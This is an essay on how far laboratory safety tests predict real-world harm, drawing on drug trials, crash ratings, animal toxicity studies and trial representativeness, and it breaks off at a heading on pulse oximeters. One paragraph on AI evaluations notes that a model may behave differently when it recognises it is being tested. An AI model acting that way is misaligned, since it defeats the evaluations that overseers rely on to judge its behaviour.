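# How well laboratory safety tests predict real-world harm

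## What must be true for a test result to hold in real use?

In a safety test, testers expose a limited number of people, objects or cases to a product under conditions they set, and count the harm that follows. Regulators, doctors, manufacturers and buyers then use that count to judge how much harm the product will do to other people under conditions nobody sets. Drug trials, vehicle crash tests, laboratory tests of respirators and evaluations of AI systems all rely on this inference. It is sometimes sound and sometimes badly wrong, and most of the differences between the two cases can be stated simply.

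Spironolactone is a cheap drug for heart failure. In RALES, a randomised trial in patients with advanced heart failure, those who took the drug had a 30% lower risk of death than those on placebo. Spironolactone can also cause hyperkalaemia, a high level of potassium in the blood that can disturb the heart's rhythm and kill suddenly. According to the review *Hypotension and Renal Dysfunction*, severe hyperkalaemia occurred in 14 RALES patients on the drug (2%) and 10 on placebo (1%), a difference that was not statistically significant. These results seem to show that spironolactone saves lives in heart failure with little risk from potassium.

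Doctors seem to have read it that way. A study in the United States found that prescriptions rose sevenfold after the trial appeared in 1999, but in 31% of cases the patient's kidney or potassium readings fell outside the trial's criteria. A Canadian study found that deaths from hyperkalaemia then rose. The review attributes much of the problem to poor use of the drug. That may well be right, and the 2% still holds for the patients in RALES, but doctors who read that figure in 1999 wanted to know about their own patients.

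The patients in RALES were the *test population*, the people tested. The *target population* is the people who will use the product, here anyone a doctor might prescribe spironolactone to. *Test conditions* are whatever the testers set, such as the dose of a drug, the fit of a mask, the supervision, the instructions or the software set-up.

The usual terms for generalizing from one population to the other come from psychology. In *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Generalized Causal Inference*, Shadish, Cook and Campbell (2002) define *internal validity* as the validity of the inference that a treatment caused the outcome observed in a study. *External validity* is the validity of the inference that the same cause-and-effect relationship holds for other persons, settings, treatments and measurements. In their account, validity is a property of inferences, and no method can guarantee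 it. A conclusion drawn from RALES can therefore be sound for people with advanced heart failure and working kidneys but unsound for people with heart failure in general.

*Predictive validity*, a narrower concept than external validity, is how closely test results track the harm that people later observe in use. Measuring it requires a second set of data, collected after the product goes on sale. Before then, people have to argue for external validity.

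In medicine, *efficacy* is how well a treatment works under trial conditions, and *effectiveness* is how well it works in ordinary care. *The “Efficacy-Effectiveness Gap”* (2016), a literature review, found that some writers attribute the difference to features of the health-care system, some to the method of measurement, and others to an interaction between a drug's biological effect and its surroundings. A better trial would shrink the gap if the method of measurement is the cause, but if the cause lies in ordinary care, even a correct trial result can mislead people who rely on it.

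The same terms apply to AI systems with small changes. A *capability evaluation* tests what a system can do, such as finding a security flaw in a program. A *behavioural safety evaluation* tests what a system tends to do when it could cause harm, such as whether it gives dangerous medical advice to a user who presses for it. The test population is a set of prompts and tasks, and the target population is the situations that arise in *deployment*, the use of the system by real users or on real work. Once testers have demonstrated a capability, the system has it regardless of who uses it. But how often a behaviour occurs depends heavily on who the users are and what they ask for, and possibly on whether the model recognises that it is being tested (evaluation awareness).

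### Where the inference breaks

A sound test can give the wrong answer about real use if the product's users differ from the people in the test, if they use the product differently, if the testers measured something other than the harm, or if the testers made too few observations.

The people in a test often differ from the people who later use the product because of how the test participants were recruited. Shadish and colleagues recall that Campbell, while working with the US Office of Naval Research, could not get access to destroyer crews and had to study submarine crews, who had high morale. An experiment on a work programme in Arkansas was run on the most job-ready applicants, which probably made the programme look better than it would have with less job-ready people. Volunteers for a safety test may likewise be healthier or more careful than buyers.

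The product or its use can also change. In an experiment in New Jersey, researchers guaranteed families an income for three years but worried that people would behave differently if they expected the money to continue. A later experiment in Seattle and Denver therefore promised some families an income for twenty years. Similarly, Viagra can be deadly when taken with certain blood-pressure medicines, but a trial of either drug alone would not show this.

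A test result also depends on what the testers measure. Shadish and colleagues note that cancer treatments rank differently depending on whether investigators look at quality of life, five years without the disease spreading, or overall survival. Safety testers often measure a stand-in, such as a blood reading, the force on a dummy or a model's refusal to answer, because the harm is slow to appear, rare or unethical to produce. The stand-in is useful only to the extent that it correlates with the harm.

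A test that records only a few cases of harm can't estimate the risk precisely, even when its conditions match those of real use. Fourteen cases of severe hyperkalaemia with spironolactone and ten without it are compatible with the drug having no effect, but also with it doubling the risk.

A result can still be useful for many purposes despite these problems. Shadish and colleagues argue that a finding generalises well enough if its direction holds, for example if a programme that helps in one town also helps to some degree in the next. They make an exception for harms such as death, where a small difference in the size of an effect can matter a lot in practice. Almost all safety testing falls under this exception. Most products harm some people wherever they are used, so a decision about whether to sell one requires knowing the rate of harm.

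### Reweighting a test result

In *External Validity*, Pearl and Bareinboim (2014) ask which assumptions, if true, would justify applying an experimental result to a population in which nobody can run the experiment. They call this kind of transfer *transportability*. They complain that the literature consists mainly of lists of things that might go wrong, and remark that "threats are safer to cite than assumptions". Nobody can work out a rate of harm from such a list.

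In their leading example, investigators run a randomised trial in Los Angeles and estimate the effect of an exposure in each age group. They then want the effect in New York, where people are older on average. If people of the same age respond alike in both cities, the investigators can keep the Los Angeles result for each age group and average those results using New York's ages:

> P\*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) · P\*(z)

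Here y is the outcome and z the age group. The expression do(x) means that investigators set the exposure to x, as opposed to watching who chooses it, and the star marks the target city. Applied to a safety test, with "users" in place of New Yorkers, the formula becomes:

> harm in use = sum over subgroups of (the subgroup's harm rate × its share of users)

A hypothetical product harms 1% of healthy users and 8% of frail ones. Healthy people volunteer for tests more readily, so only 5% of test participants are frail, compared with 40% of buyers.

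| | Harm rate | Share of test population | Share of users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 1% | 95% | 60% |
| Frail | 8% | 5% | 40% |
| Overall harm | | 1.35% | 3.8% |

The test result is 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 8% = 1.35%. In the market, the result is 0.60 × 1% + 0.40 × 8% = 3.8%, nearly three times as much, even though the test was done correctly and the product did not change.

Suppose that everybody in the test took a precaution, that half of real users skip it, and that skipping it doubles the risk. Average risk then rises by half, from 3.8% to 5.7%, which is more than four times the test result. The 5.7% figure assumes that frail and healthy users skip the precaution equally often. The rate is 7.1% if the half who skip it include all the frail users, and 4.3% if they are all healthy. A survey that reported only that half of users skip the precaution would not show which of these rates applies.

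The formula's most important assumption is that each subgroup has the same harm rate in the test as in real use. A frail person in the test, for example, must run the same risk as a frail person at home. The subgroups must therefore capture every difference between the two populations that affects the risk of harm. The formula also requires each subgroup's share of real users, and a manufacturer may have no record of how many of its customers are frail.

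Reweighting by subgroup can also mislead when the subgroup label only goes along with the trait that affects people's response. Pearl and Bareinboim replace age in their example with language proficiency, which has no effect on response but is associated with age, which does. Suppose proficiency differs between the two cities. If New Yorkers pick up language skills earlier and the cities have the same mix of ages, the Los Angeles result applies unchanged, and reweighting by proficiency would make it wrong. If the cities differ in age, the investigators need to adjust the result. When nobody has recorded age, the data fit both explanations. Pearl and Bareinboim conclude that transportability is a causal question that statistics alone cannot settle. For the invented product, suppose testers identify frail people by their use of a walking frame. If a health service began to hand out free frames,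 the share of users with frames would rise, and so would the reweighted harm rate, although nobody had become frailer.

The simple formula also fails when the exposure itself changes the variable that defines the subgroups. This happens with a *surrogate endpoint*, a marker that investigators measure because the real outcome is too slow or too expensive to measure. Pearl and Bareinboim imagine a long trial in which cholesterol turns out to predict heart disease. Manufacturers rush to sell products that lower cholesterol, and levels in the population shift. To reassess the original drug, investigators must now weight the trial's results by how common each cholesterol level is among people who take the drug in the changed population, rather than in the population as a whole. Observing those people is enough only if, among other conditions, the shift came from a change in how people respond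 to the drug and not from a hidden change in who takes it.

### When a subgroup was never tested

Suppose the testers of the invented product had recruited no frail people. They would report a harm rate of 1%, and the rate in the market would be 0.60 × 1% + 0.40 × (the unknown rate among frail people). Since that unknown rate could be anywhere from 0% to 100%, the market rate could be anywhere from 0.6% to 40.6%. Testing more healthy volunteers would make the 1% estimate more precise but would barely change that range.

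Shadish and colleagues think that both science and society need inferences to cases nobody has studied yet, and they disagree with scientists who would answer only for the questions they have studied. They point out that the US General Accounting Office regularly advised Congress using studies that only partly matched the policy under consideration. They consider such inferences reasonable because a new case usually differs from the old one in only some respects. They also list the kinds of reasoning scientists use to make these inferences, including surface similarity, a causal explanation of how the effect comes about, and extrapolation beyond the range of the sample, which they rate as much harder than filling in values within it.

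If a test gives no rate for frail people, someone might estimate it at 8% because frail people had roughly that rate with a similar product. This may be a good guess, but it depends on how similar the products are, and the test provides no evidence for it.

### Relative effects and absolute risks

Sometimes only part of a result carries over to a new setting. *Who benefits from medical interventions?* (Smith and Egger, 1994) gives the example of a treatment that reduces the risk of a bad outcome by 40%, which is a *relative* effect. For patients whose risk falls from 5% to 3%, the *absolute* reduction is two percentage points. For patients who start with a 20% risk, the treatment lowers it to 12% if the relative effect holds, an absolute reduction of eight points.

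The ratio should vary less than the difference when accident rates change. A precaution that prevents two in five accidents can do so whether accidents are common or rare, provided they are the same sort of accident. The number it prevents depends on how many would have happened without it. In the invented example, skipping the precaution doubles the risk, from 1% to 2% for healthy users and from 8% to 16% for frail ones. Testers who studied only healthy users and applied the one-point difference to frail users would predict a harm rate of 9% instead of the true 16%.

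Medical research provides evidence for this. Furukawa, Guyatt and Griffith (2002) examined how well different summaries of treatment effects held up across patients whose risk without treatment (baseline risk) differed. The best relative measures had concordance rates of at least 82%, even where baseline risk differed substantially. The rates for the difference in absolute risk were 54% to 65%.

So the relative effect is more likely to carry over than the absolute difference, but it may not. It cannot hold everywhere, since nothing can double a risk that already exceeds 50%, and it may not have held for spironolactone. *Long-Term Effects of Spironolactone on Kidney Function and Hyperkalemia-Associated Hospitalization* found 54.79 hospital admissions for hyperkalaemia per 1,000 person-years among patients with chronic kidney disease who took the drug, against 18.57 among those who did not.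 After statistical adjustment, the risk was about three times as high in users. The counts in RALES, 14 against 10 in groups of similar size, suggest a ratio nearer 1.4. The comparison is rough, because doctors, not chance, decided which kidney patients took the drug, because a hospital admission is a different measure from a blood reading, and because 24 cases are too few to estimate a ratio precisely. Still, a doctor who had applied either the ratio or the difference from RALES to these patients would probably have expected too little harm.

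Converting a relative effect into a number of injuries also requires the baseline risk in the target population, which has to come from outside the test. The test must also have a comparison group, because without one there is no ratio to apply.

### Why testers still control the conditions

When a product is tested on ordinary users in ordinary circumstances, it is hard to tell whether the product caused the harm they suffer. Doctors may give a drug to their sickest patients, and careless people may skip precautions and also get hurt in other ways. Randomly assigning people to the product or to a comparison group deals with this, but the organisations willing to accept random assignment are probably less typical than the rest. Recruiting a more varied group makes the results noisier, so the test has to be larger and costs more.

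Methodologists have disagreed sharply about whether internal or external validity matters more. Campbell and Stanley wrote in 1963 that internal validity is the "sine qua non" of an experiment. The psychologist Lee Cronbach replied in 1982 that it is "trivial, past-tense, and local", and that external validity deserves the attention because it concerns future cases. Yet Campbell and Stanley also called designs strong in both respects their ideal, and named generalisation to applied settings as the goal of research on teaching, a remark that, according to Shadish and colleagues, readers almost always overlook. Cronbach seems to have the better case when estimating how many people a product will hurt, but only once someone has shown that the product causes the harm.

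Control also lets other laboratories repeat a result. In the 1990s Judah Folkman's team in Boston reported that the drug Endostatin shrank tumours. Other respected researchers could not reproduce the effect, even with drugs from Folkman's own laboratory. They succeeded after travelling there and learning how to make, transport, store and handle the drug, and where and how deep to inject it. Without fixed conditions, nobody could have settled whether the effect was real. Such a product may also fail in real use if nobody there has had the training.

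The last reason is to protect the people in the test. The RALES criteria ruled out patients with a creatinine level above 2.5 mg/dL, a sign of failing kidneys, or with potassium already above 5.0 mEq/L. Including them would have been hard to justify, since a drug that raises potassium is most dangerous to these patients. But excluding them removes the subgroup with the highest expected rate of harm, so the formula is missing its most important number. Once the drug was in general use, nearly a third of the patients in the American study belonged to that subgroup.

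## How well have safety tests predicted real harm where someone checked?

Car crash ratings can be checked against real deaths because cars with poor ratings can still be sold, and governments count the people who die in both well-rated and poorly rated cars.

### Crash ratings and deaths on the road

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, rates cars as good, acceptable, marginal or poor. In its side test, a 1,500 kg barrier built to resemble the front of an SUV or pickup hits the driver's side at 50 km/h. Dummies the size of a small woman sit in the driver's seat and behind it. The testers measure the forces on the dummies and how far the side of the car is pushed in.

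Teoh and Lund, in *IIHS Side Crash Test Ratings and Occupant Death Risk in Real-World Crashes*, compared these ratings with driver deaths in the United States from 2000 to 2009. Both worked for the Institute, so they were checking their employer's test. They took the deaths from a federal census of fatal crashes and estimated the number of drivers in left-side crashes from a national sample of police reports. Every car in the study had head and torso side airbags as standard, so differences in death risk between ratings could not be due to some cars lacking those airbags.

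| Rating (driver only) | Driver deaths | Deaths per million registered vehicle years | Deaths per 100,000 left-side crashes | Odds of death compared with poor, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 150 | 4.35 | 92 | 0.30 |
| Acceptable | 44 | 6.81 | 136 | 0.36 |
| Marginal | 99 | 12.32 | 190 | 0.51 |
| Poor | 64 | 17.11 | 347 | 1.00 |

Deaths per registered car depend on how often a car crashes and how well it protects the driver. If good-rated cars more often have electronic stability control, which prevents crashes, they will have fewer deaths per car for reasons unrelated to the side test. Counting deaths per crash instead removes most of this problem. The death rate was about 75% lower in good-rated cars than in poor-rated ones per registered car, and about 73% lower per crash, so the difference seems to come mainly from protection.

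The drivers and the cars also differed in other ways. Drivers aged 65 and over were about twice as likely to die in a left-side crash as those aged 30 to 64, and an extra 500 lb (227 kg) of car weight lowered the odds of death by about 18%. Teoh and Lund adjusted for these differences with logistic regression, in effect comparing good-rated and poor-rated cars of the same type and weight, with drivers of the same sex and age group. The odds of death were 76% lower in good-rated cars than in poor-rated cars before this adjustment and 70% lower after it. The US road safety agency had made a similar adjustment in an earlier study of head-on collisions (NHTSA 1994). It calculated how many belted drivers it would expect to die given the cars' weights and the drivers' age and sex, and found a statistically significant correlation between poor test scores and deaths above that number.

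Regression can only adjust for recorded factors, and crash databases do not record how recklessly people drive. This makes one of Teoh and Lund's results a little worrying. Cars rated good in the side test also had 57% fewer frontal-impact deaths per registered car than those rated poor, and 65% fewer rear-impact deaths, close to the 68% reduction for people sitting on the struck side. Teoh and Lund think a stronger passenger compartment helps in many kinds of crash. That is plausible, but we would see much the same pattern if careful people bought the better-rated cars. The similar results per crash count against the explanation that careful buyers caused the pattern, but Teoh and Lund acknowledge that drivers of poor-rated cars might still get into more serious side crashes.

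Comparing two cars in the same collision avoids some of this. *Relationships of frontal offset crash test results to real-world driver fatality rates* (2005) compared IIHS frontal ratings with driver deaths. When a good-rated and a poor-rated vehicle of similar type collided head-on, the driver of the good-rated one had about 74% lower odds of dying, with a confidence interval from 28% to 91%. Across all two-vehicle crashes, the estimate fell to 34% and was not statistically significant. IIHS gave car buyers the 74% figure, which applies to the crashes most like the test.

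Ratings from newer tests may reflect smaller differences in risk between cars. In 2012, IIHS introduced a frontal test in which only a quarter of the car's width hits the barrier, at 40 mph. *IIHS small overlap frontal crash test ratings and real-world driver death risk* (Teoh and Monfort, 2023) found that drivers of good-rated vehicles were 12% less likely to die in a frontal crash than drivers of poor-rated ones. By 2012 nearly all new vehicles earned a good rating in the older frontal test, so even those rated poor in the new one were probably fairly safe. The type of vehicle also matters, since US frontal ratings have matched the road record of passenger cars well but have failed to predict driver deaths in trucks.

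### Two cars in one crash

Swedish researchers have built the whole comparison on pairs of cars. Euro NCAP, the European crash-test programme, awards stars for performance in frontal and side tests. Lie and Tingvall (2002), in *How Do Euro NCAP Results Correlate with Real-Life Injury Risks?*, took Swedish police reports of collisions between two cars from 1994 to 2000. For each star rating they calculated:

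> relative risk = (both drivers injured + only the rated car's driver injured) / (both drivers injured + only the other driver injured)

For severe and fatal injuries, this gives (68 + 59) / (68 + 140) = 0.61 for three-star cars and (55 + 80) / (55 + 91) = 0.92 for two-star cars. The other cars represent the average car on the road, and because both drivers were in the same crash, differences in closing speed, road and weather largely cancel out.

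Weight affects the comparison because the heavier of two colliding cars changes speed less. The three-star cars weighed 1,450 kg on average and the two-star cars 1,260 kg. Lie and Tingvall estimated that each 100 kg changed the risk of injury by 7%, and used this to correct for the weights of both cars. The relative risks became 0.75 for three-star cars and 0.89 for two-star cars. The risk in three-star cars was therefore 16% lower than in two-star cars, rather than 34% lower, so weight accounted for about half of the original difference. Four-star cars had a slightly lower relative risk, 0.70, but they had been in only 59 crashes with a severe or fatal injury.

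Later Swedish data support the general result. In police reports of about 202,000 two-car crashes, five-star cars had a 22% (±4 percentage points) lower risk of serious or fatal injury than two-star cars, and a 40% (±16 percentage points) lower risk of fatal injury.

Lie and Tingvall are nevertheless reluctant to say that the test predicts injuries, particularly for individual models. Manufacturers that take safety seriously may do well both in tests and on the road, so a car designed only to score well might not protect people in a real crash.

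These studies also show only that ratings put groups of cars in roughly the right order. To turn a rating into an expected number of deaths, one would still need to know the baseline risk on the road and whether women are as well protected as men.

### Toxicity in animals and in people

Animal tests of drugs are harder to check than crash tests, because a bad enough result can prevent a drug from ever reaching people.

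Olson, Betton and colleagues (2000), in *Concordance of the Toxicity of Pharmaceuticals in Humans and in Animals*, asked twelve drug companies for cases in which a drug had turned out to be toxic in human trials. They counted only toxicities serious enough to end development, limit the dose, require monitoring of drug levels or restrict which patients could take it. The companies reported 221 such toxicities from 150 compounds. Their toxicologists then checked the animal studies and found that the same organ had been affected in 71% of cases. Studies in non-rodents, mostly dogs, had picked up 63% of the human toxicities, and studies in rodents, mostly rats, had picked up 43%.

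The 71% may be somewhat too high. The toxicologists already knew which organ the drug had damaged in people when they looked for a match in animals, and company staff decided what counted as a match. More importantly, Olson and colleagues collected only drugs that had harmed people, so their figure is the test's *sensitivity*, the share of human toxicities that the animals also showed. A useless test that flagged every organ for every drug would have a sensitivity of 100%.

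Measuring false alarms also requires data on drugs that did not harm people. Monticello and colleagues (2017) included such drugs in a dataset of 182, assembled on behalf of a consortium of pharmaceutical companies. Liu and Fan (2026), in *A large-scale concordance study of toxicity findings across preclinical species and humans*, cite two results from it. When animals showed a toxicity, people did too in 43% of cases (the *positive predictive value*), and when animals showed none, people showed none either in 86% of cases (the *negative predictive value*). *Six decades of evidence*, a response in a dispute about animal testing and drug failure, adds that animals showed a toxicity in 48% of the cases where people did (the *sensitivity*) and showed none in 84% of the cases where people showed none (the *specificity*).

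These four percentages fit together if people suffered the toxicity in about one in five comparisons. For 1,000 comparisons, the table would then look roughly like this:

| | Toxicity in people | No toxicity in people | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity in animals | 96 | 128 | 224 |
| No toxicity in animals | 104 | 672 | 776 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

Dividing by the column totals gives a sensitivity of 48% (96 of 200) and a specificity of 84% (672 of 800). Dividing by the row totals gives a positive predictive value of 43% (96 of 224) and a negative predictive value of 87% (672 of 776), which differs from the published 86% only because of rounding.

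The animal tests missed more than half of the human toxicities. When they found no toxicity, the drug was also non-toxic in humans 87% of the time, which is the more useful figure for a company about to give a drug to its first volunteers. But 80% of the comparisons involved no human toxicity, so a company that skipped the animal tests and always guessed "no toxicity" would have been right 80% of the time. A clean animal result improves on that by only seven percentage points.

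This explains most of an apparent disagreement in the literature. Monticello and colleagues concluded that a lack of toxicity in animals strongly predicts a lack of it in the clinic. Liu and Fan, who work at Johnson & Johnson and analysed 7,565 drugs, concluded that animal studies have only a limited ability to predict that people will be unharmed. They rely on *likelihood ratios*, which, unlike predictive values, do not depend directly on how common the toxicity is. In the table above, an animal finding is three times as frequent when people are harmed as when they are not (48% / 16%). A clean animal result is only 1.6 times as frequent when people are unharmed as when they are harmed (84% / 52%). A ratio of 1 would mean the result carried no information, and most of Liu and Fan's ratios for clean results were close to 1.

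Their sample also has weaknesses. They included only drugs with at least one recorded adverse event in animals and one in people, and they had to estimate the number of true negatives because nobody measures or reports every possible effect of every drug. Still, I see little conflict between the two sets of results.

A positive predictive value can be misleading on its own. *Pre-clinical animal models are poor predictors of human toxicities*, which covers 108 cancer drugs in their first human trials, reports a median positive predictive value of 65% and a median negative predictive value of 50%. This means that a type of toxicity appeared in patients about 65% of the time when animals had shown it and about 50% of the time when they had not. In Monticello and colleagues' data, the corresponding figures were 43% and 14%, so the animal result made far more difference to what one should expect,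 even though the positive predictive value was lower.

All these datasets lack the drugs that companies abandoned after animal tests, and *Six decades of evidence* points out that nobody knows what those drugs would have done to people. The figures understate how much harm animal tests catch if most of those drugs would have harmed people, and understate the false alarms if most would have been harmless. Some datasets also leave out drugs that failed in human trials. *A big data approach to the concordance of the toxicity of pharmaceuticals*, for example, used 3,290 approved drugs and formulations.

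### Harm found after approval

Once a drug is on sale, evidence about harm comes from *post-market surveillance*. Doctors, patients and manufacturers report suspected side effects to the regulator, and researchers search medical records for the same problems. The regulator can then add a warning to the label or, in the worst cases, have the drug withdrawn. The most prominent warning on an American label is the boxed warning.

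Downing and colleagues (2017) counted safety actions for new drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved between 2001 and 2010. About a third later needed a significant safety action, most often a new boxed warning, as summarized in the systematic review *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality*. The review also cites an older finding that only half of new boxed warnings came within seven years of a drug's introduction, so a check two or three years after approval would miss many of them.

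Drugs that the FDA approves quickly seem to have more safety problems after approval. *Analysis of Postapproval Clinical Trials of Therapeutics* cites studies that link faster approval to more safety events, and notes that faster routes often allow fewer and shorter trials. *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality* reports that drugs from accelerated pathways were 3.5 times as likely to receive a boxed warning later. Less testing may be the reason, but these drugs also tend to treat serious diseases and may be more toxic themselves.

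How often drugs turn out to have safety problems after approval depends heavily on what one counts. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval* found that 36 of 52 cancer drugs (69%) had some safety action after approval, the first typically after about two years. Most of these actions were ordinary additions to the label's warnings. At most 12 of the drugs (23%) had a boxed warning, a safety communication or a safety-related withdrawal. The study had no comparison group of drugs with traditional approval, so it cannot show that accelerated approval caused any of these actions.

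Whether a drug gets a safety action may depend partly on how much it is used. Among the drugs whose approval the FDA later made permanent, 79% had a safety action, compared with 55% of those that left the market. The difference could be due to chance, but it is plausible because a drug that stays on sale reaches more patients and doctors have longer to notice its effects.

Under-reporting also distorts comparisons between drugs. Suppose a new drug damages the liver of 200 in every 100,000 patients, and doctors report one case in ten, so the regulator receives 20 reports per 100,000 patients. An older drug damages the liver of 400 in every 100,000, but doctors are used to it and report only one case in fifty, so the regulator receives 8. The new drug then looks two and a half times as dangerous as the older one, although it is actually half as dangerous. The comparison is even less reliable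 if the regulator doesn't know how many people took each drug.

Medical records help with this because they cover patients who were not harmed and patients who never took the drug. The main difficulty is then confounding. Patients who got the drug may have been sicker to begin with, as with the kidney patients on spironolactone. Researchers can adjust for age or kidney function, as Teoh and Lund adjusted for weight and age, but they can't adjust for a doctor's impression that a patient looks frail if it was never recorded.

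Liu and Fan excluded post-marketing reports because the standards for them are looser and more variable. This is reasonable, but it means their comparison of animals and people stops just before most patients start taking the drug.

### What the better predictors have in common

The studies differ too much to rank the tests, but tests seem to predict harm better when they measure something close to the way it happens. Teoh and Lund checked which parts of the side crash rating predicted deaths. With all the parts in one model, only the structure rating, based on how far the side pillar moved inwards, was statistically significant. The odds of death were 87% lower in cars with a good structure rating than in those with a poor one. The dummies' torso and pelvis readings did not clearly improve the prediction. Almost every car in the study had a good head and neck rating, so the data could not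 show whether that rating predicts deaths.

Specific, measurable effects also carry over from animals to people better than vague ones. For conventional small-molecule drugs, Liu and Fan found a positive likelihood ratio of 16 for neutropenia, a shortage of a type of white blood cell, and 10 for anaemia. For "hepatotoxicity", a label that covers several kinds of liver damage, the ratio was only 2.2 across all drugs. Fatigue, which animals cannot report, also did badly. Psychiatric disorders made up less than 1% of the animal findings but 5.4% of recorded adverse events in people on small-molecule drugs.

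The severity of the test also matters. Euro NCAP's tests simulate serious crashes, and Lie and Tingvall found that cars with more stars protected drivers better against severe and fatal injuries. They found no clear difference once they included minor injuries, which made up most of the total. Some "minor" injuries, such as neck injuries, cause lasting health problems, so doing well in a severe crash test doesn't establish that a car is safe in a mild crash.

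Animal tests are better at predicting harm that appears early. In Olson and colleagues' survey, 94% of the human toxicities that also occurred in animals first appeared in animal studies lasting a month or less. Animals had shown 75% of the toxicities that emerged in the first phase of human trials, but only 52% of those that emerged in the third. Animal tests did much worse for drugs that were later withdrawn from the market. Olson and colleagues cite two reviews covering roughly 1960 to 1990. In one, animal data could have predicted 4 of 24 cases, and in the other, only 6 of 114 toxicities had a counterpart in animals. Most of these reactions were very rare and unrelated to dose, so larger doses in animals would probably not have revealed them, and ordinary human trials were too small to detect them.

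## What happens when the people tested differ from the people exposed?

Human trials also miss harm because they often leave out the people most likely to suffer it. *A Digital Tool for Clinical Evidence–Driven Guideline Development* (Mumtaz, McMinn and colleagues, 2025) cites a systematic review of 305 trials of treatments for physical illness. Half of those trials excluded more than three-quarters of people with the illness, most often because they were old, had other illnesses or took other medicines.

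### How people drop out of the sample

Every trial has written eligibility criteria. Some criteria protect participants, as the potassium limit in the spironolactone trial did, and others keep the sample uniform. *A literature review on the representativeness of randomized controlled trial samples* (Kennedy-Martin et al., 2015) covers 52 studies that compared trial participants with ordinary patients or applied trial criteria to ordinary patients. In mental health, 16 of 18 sets of criteria would have excluded more than half of the patients, as would 12 of 18 in cancer and 8 of 18 in cardiology.

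A single criterion can exclude most of the people a drug is meant to treat. *The feasibility of using serious adverse event rates* (Alsallumi, 2025) reviews studies in which suicide risk alone would have excluded 62% of people with major depression and 58% of people with bipolar disorder. Investigators have an obvious reason to leave these people out, but they then learn little about whether the drug makes suicide more or less likely. Looser criteria might not help much. In one study that Kennedy-Martin and colleagues cite, researchers kept only the criteria they thought necessary for safety, and nearly 75% of patients with depression were still ineligible.

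Eligibility criteria explain only part of the difference between trial participants and patients. In *Assessing the representativeness of trials of Sodium-glucose Cotransporter-2 inhibitors*, Hanlon, Wightman and colleagues (2025) used individual records to compare 41,395 participants in 25 trials of these diabetes drugs with 29,544 people in Wales whose doctors had prescribed one. They also checked which of the Welsh patients each trial would have accepted. In trials that did not seek out high-risk patients, participants generally had 40% to 60% fewer other long-term conditions than the eligible Welsh patients, who in turn had only 10% to 20% fewer than the ineligible ones. Most of the gap was therefore between participants and patients the trials could have enrolled.

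The difference between the people tested and the people exposed seems to arise before screening. Lees, Crowther and colleagues (2024), in *Participant characteristics and exclusion from phase 3/4 industry funded trials*, looked at who fails the screening visit before enrolment. In these trials of chronic conditions, age, race and the number of other illnesses did not strongly predict failure. If screening doesn't remove the sicker patients, they must mostly have been missing already, because they weren't invited or said no. Kennedy-Martin and colleagues report suggestions that the most severely ill heart patients are less likely to consent, and that people who answer an advertisement differ from those whom doctors recruit in a clinic. In one study, people with depression who joined a drug trial were more drawn to new experiences than those who did not join.

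Consent rules exclude others outright. According to *How often do Australian government-funded interventional trials exclude adults with intellectual disability*, 28.6% of the cancer trials it covers excluded people for being unable to consent, without assessing whether they could. In 22% of the cancer trials, staff could exclude people at their discretion. These rules protect people from research they do not understand, but as a result, doctors have to treat cancer patients with intellectual disabilities using drugs tested on other people.

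Some groups can be heavily underrepresented in trials. *Equity and representation in oncology clinical evidence for FDA-approved treatments* compares enrolment in cancer trials with population estimates for the United States. Black participants enrolled at about a quarter of the expected rate and Hispanic participants at half. Enrolment was 17% below the expected rate for women and 14% below for older adults.

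People who stay out of a trial can also fare much worse than those who enter. Alsallumi describes a study of heart attack patients in which 7.1% of eligible patients who did not enrol died in hospital, compared with 3.6% of those who took part. In a stroke study, however, bleeding in the brain was more common among trial participants than among other patients (6% against 2%), possibly because of the treatments being tested.

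### What measures of representativeness can show

In *Comparing clinical trial population representativeness to real-world populations*, Tan and colleagues (2022) compared 43,895 trials, covering 989 drugs and 286 conditions, with 5,685,738 people in England. A comparison this broad can show which diseases and drugs have trial samples least like the patients, and so where doctors should be most cautious.

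Comparing the ages and diagnoses of participants and patients can show who is missing from a trial, but not whether the drug harms those people more. If frail and healthy people had the same rate of harm, a trial without frail people would still estimate that rate correctly. A sample can also match the patients on every recorded trait and mislead because of an unrecorded one. *Measuring representation in clinical trials* gives the example of clopidogrel, which prevents blood clots but works less well in people with certain variants of the CYP2C19 gene. Investigators could match their participants to the target population on age and sex and still have too few carriers of these variants.

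Measures based on eligibility criteria also miss differences between trial participants and the patients who meet a trial's criteria. *Translating evidence into practice* tests whether applying a trial's result only to eligible patients gets round the exclusions, and finds that selecting patients this way often makes the group less like the trial participants on some characteristics, including the proportion of women.

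Hanlon and colleagues also compared *serious adverse events*, a more direct measure of harm. A serious adverse event is one that kills a participant, puts them in hospital, threatens their life or disables them, whether or not the drug caused it. If trial participants are as ill as ordinary patients, they should die or go into hospital about as often. The researchers therefore calculated how many such events to expect from the rate among eligible Welsh patients of the same age and sex. In the trials that did not seek out high-risk patients, participants often had only a quarter to a half of the expected number. Adjusting for the number of other illnesses narrowed the gap but did not close it where it was large.

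This makes it hard to correct a trial by reweighting, since the trial participants were evidently healthier in ways that a count of diagnoses misses. *Assessing trial representativeness using serious adverse events* cites a study of psoriasis with the same result. Patients in a UK register had more serious adverse events than trial participants, even after researchers had reweighted the register to resemble the trials.

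In four large trials of the diabetes drugs, however, participants had serious adverse events about as often as eligible Welsh patients, or more often. These trials tested whether the drugs prevent heart attacks, strokes, deaths and kidney decline, and they recruited high-risk patients. Clinical guidelines rely heavily on them, so the usual complaint about unrepresentative trials has less force here.

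Even this reassurance applies only to people who already get the drugs. In Denmark, doctors were less likely to prescribe them to frail patients, so comparing trial participants with treated patients may understate how much the participants differ from everyone who could benefit. In Wales, the share of people with type 2 diabetes on these drugs rose from 1.5% in 2015 to 11.4% in 2024, and patients who started them later in that period had more illnesses than those who started earlier. Doctors could begin prescribing the drugs to people unlike those tested, as they did with spironolactone.

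### Pulse oximeters

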